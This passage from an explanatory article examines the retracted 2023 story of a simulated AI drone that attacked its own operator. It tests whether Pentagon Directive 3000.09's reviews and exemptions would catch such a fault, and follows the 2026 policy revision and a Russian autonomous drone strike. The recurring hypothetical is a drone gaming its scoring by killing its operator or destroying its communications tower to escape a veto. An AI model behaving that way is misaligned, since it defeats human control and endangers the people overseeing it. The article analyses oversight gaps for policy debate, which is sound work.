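In mid-June 2023, nearly two weeks after the retractions, DefenseScoop asked specialists in military AI about the affair. Jack Shanahan, who had told the site that the story couldn't have happened as described, defended Hamilton the most. He thought it unfair to treat a man whose job was testing AI as a "crazy colonel", and called him one of the rare insiders who "really gets it". He criticised the Air Force for its silence, which he called "a lost opportunity", and said it could have had Hamilton explain to 20 defence reporters how the military tests such systems.

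DefenseScoop had asked for an interview with Hamilton. The Air Force did not grant one, and instead sent the statement that blamed "inaccurate reporting".

Paul Scharre said the Pentagon's instinct is to "put up this defensive shield and not engage". He could see why officials had done so here, after a colonel made a point about AI safety imprecisely, but he didn't think it helped. He wanted more dialogue between the Pentagon, AI safety experts and the public. Emelia Probasco had worried from the start that "science fiction-type fears" would dominate the story. She was glad that officers like Hamilton thought about AI systems doing things their makers never wanted, but feared the coverage would make it harder for the Pentagon to show that it was proceeding cautiously.

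Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, gave the most favourable reading. He wrote in an emailed statement that the thought experiment was an example of the department "taking safety seriously", because it was considering hazards "even before a simulation", and that this should increase public confidence. But according to Hamilton's correction, the scenario came from outside the military. Repeating it at a conference shows that Hamilton took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that his department did. Horowitz did not name any test or design rule that the department had changed because of the scenario.

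### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Shanahan based his confidence on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, four months before Hamilton's talk. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, explained the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Horowitz helped steer the revision, so two of the four people DefenseScoop quoted had worked on the policy.

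The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and rank targets, but it is intended to attack only those an operator has selected.

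Weapons of both types must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. Both types must also go through realistic testing, including a search for "unanticipated emergent behavior", or behaviour that nobody designed. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its operator intended, it must break off or get further instructions.

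Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military puts them into use. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. For the second approval, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

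### Whether the review would have caught the fault

Shanahan's claim holds only if the senior review would apply to Hamilton's drone, which depends on what the drone does when it receives no message from its operator.

| Version of the drone | Type under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only after a "go" | semi-autonomous | not required |
| Fires unless it receives a "no-go" | autonomous | required twice |
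| Exists only in a research simulation | either | not yet required |

This supports Shanahan's position fairly well. A drone that needs a "go" for every strike would not need review by senior officials, but it would also gain nothing by killing its operator. The dangerous version, which treats silence as permission, would normally need that review.

But the classification depends on what the designers intend, and a weapon's software may be capable of more than they intend. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Such a drone could be exempt from the senior review even though it was technically able to fire without permission.

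One of the exemptions covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend a drone or another uncrewed vehicle against equipment rather than people. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense (*DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, 2023) that in enemy territory "almost any weapon could be construed as 'defending' the platform". The drone in Hamilton's scenario hunts missile sites that could shoot it down, so a programme office could at least try to argue that the exemption applies.

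Another exemption covers defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases. Since 2023 it has included networked weapons away from the base they protect. As Breaking Defense notes, such a weapon may keep firing if the network fails and its remote supervisor can no longer see what is happening or give orders. Hamilton's story also depends on a rule that lets the drone keep firing after it loses contact with its operator.

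The senior review also starts too late to catch faults during early research. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. Hamilton described a drone that was still being trained in a simulator, so the senior officials might never have heard of it.

There is also no public record of the review finding a problem with any weapon. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. By early 2023, officials would no longer comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive.

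The ordinary testing requirement supports Shanahan better because it has no exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Testers looking for emergent behaviour might well discover that a drone attacks its own communications tower if they include a tower in the test. But the directive contains nothing specific about scoring rules, and Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told the military news site The War Horse that it is "very difficult" to test AI systems in all the environments that matter. The directive gives the Pentagon several chances to find the fault Hamilton described before a drone reaches the battlefield, but Shanahan promised more than that.

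### The directive in 2026

The policy is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which the drone Hamilton described did not do. The memorandum also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

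A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the rewrite. He first asked how it would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He was more concerned that enemies might trick hastily fielded weapons into friendly fire than about a scenario like Hamilton's. That risk is closer to the brittleness Hamilton had warned about.

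NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the following week that Gallego had received no reply. A defence official told the site that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't require this. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human input, and sets out how to get such a weapon approved.

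Horowitz, who had left government by then, told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should pass a law setting out the human role in decisions to use force. The Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, and would forbid it to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill, like the directive, leaves that phrase vague. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

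*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should change to cover software that assigns targets to many drones at once, since that software may soon make the decision to strike. A fault in its goals could then affect every weapon it directs.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 directive still appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

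### Hamilton's later interviews

Hamilton was still chief of AI test and operations in October 2023, when he appeared on Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast. The museum's list of takeaways, written in its own words, starts with a "Hollywood Bias" that makes AI seem scarier than it is. According to the list, AI is "just software and math" and has to follow narrow rules that humans set. The museum also wrote that AI will probably never be fully autonomous, because it inherits the biases of the people who program it, so humans will always need to be present. Hamilton was most excited about people and AI working together, for example to help radiologists find cancer.

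This is very different in tone from his London remarks and from the "downfall" he had warned of in 2022. Yet the drone in his story also follows narrow rules set by humans, and the human who is present becomes its victim. Narrow rules and human supervision are reassuring only if the rules are good and the supervision works. Hamilton may have made that point on the podcast, but the museum's takeaways don't include it.

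In 2024 Hamilton spoke to the Air Force's *Airman Magazine*. In *At Altitude*, Eddins introduced the interview by describing how the arts and social media portray AI as machines that "violently express their angst against their creators". Eddins did not mention that Hamilton had told a similar story. According to the published summary of his views, Hamilton called AI an integral part of the military and society, and wanted the Air Force to develop it ethically and retrain its workforce. An AI app wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence of what he stressed.

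By November 2024 Hamilton had retired from the Air Force and was chief executive of STEM-ed. The notes to *AI and Autonomous Systems*, his episode of the podcast Ecosystemic Futures, emphasise "justified confidence" in AI, along with ethical frameworks and education. The phrase suggests trust that depends on evidence, which is how a test pilot might talk about AI.

Davies's interview with Hamilton is the one most likely to revisit the London talk. It is an episode of the aviation podcast *10 Percent True* called *Cinco Hamilton*, which was online by June 2026. The episode notes give no broadcast date. They list a chapter of nearly eight minutes called "Thought Exercise Presentation", but don't describe the exercise or mention the London talk, and no transcript appears to be public. The next chapter is about how to ensure that an AI drone "Doesn't Hit the Bus", so the exercise may have been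 about bystanders instead of an operator. They also discuss ethical limits that nobody should cross, keeping AI out of nuclear decisions, testing AI through "millions of simulations", and a book Hamilton has written.

The published notes for these four interviews all mention ethics, the lesson Hamilton drew in London from his story of a drone killing its operator, but none mentions the story itself.

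### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, operators sent the drone towards the station, and its software picked a target on the final approach. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a nearby building and never reached them. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukrainian specialists pointed to missing remote-control antennas as one sign of autonomy, although it is unclear whether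 they meant this drone or others like it. The drone in Hamilton's scenario attacks its own side because that earns it more points, whereas the one in Zaporizhzhia was going after the kind of target its makers had chosen and missed. If it had no link to an operator, there was no veto to get around, and nobody could have called it off as it approached the building. The operators had also sent it to a petrol station, where civilians might have died even if it had hit the tanks.
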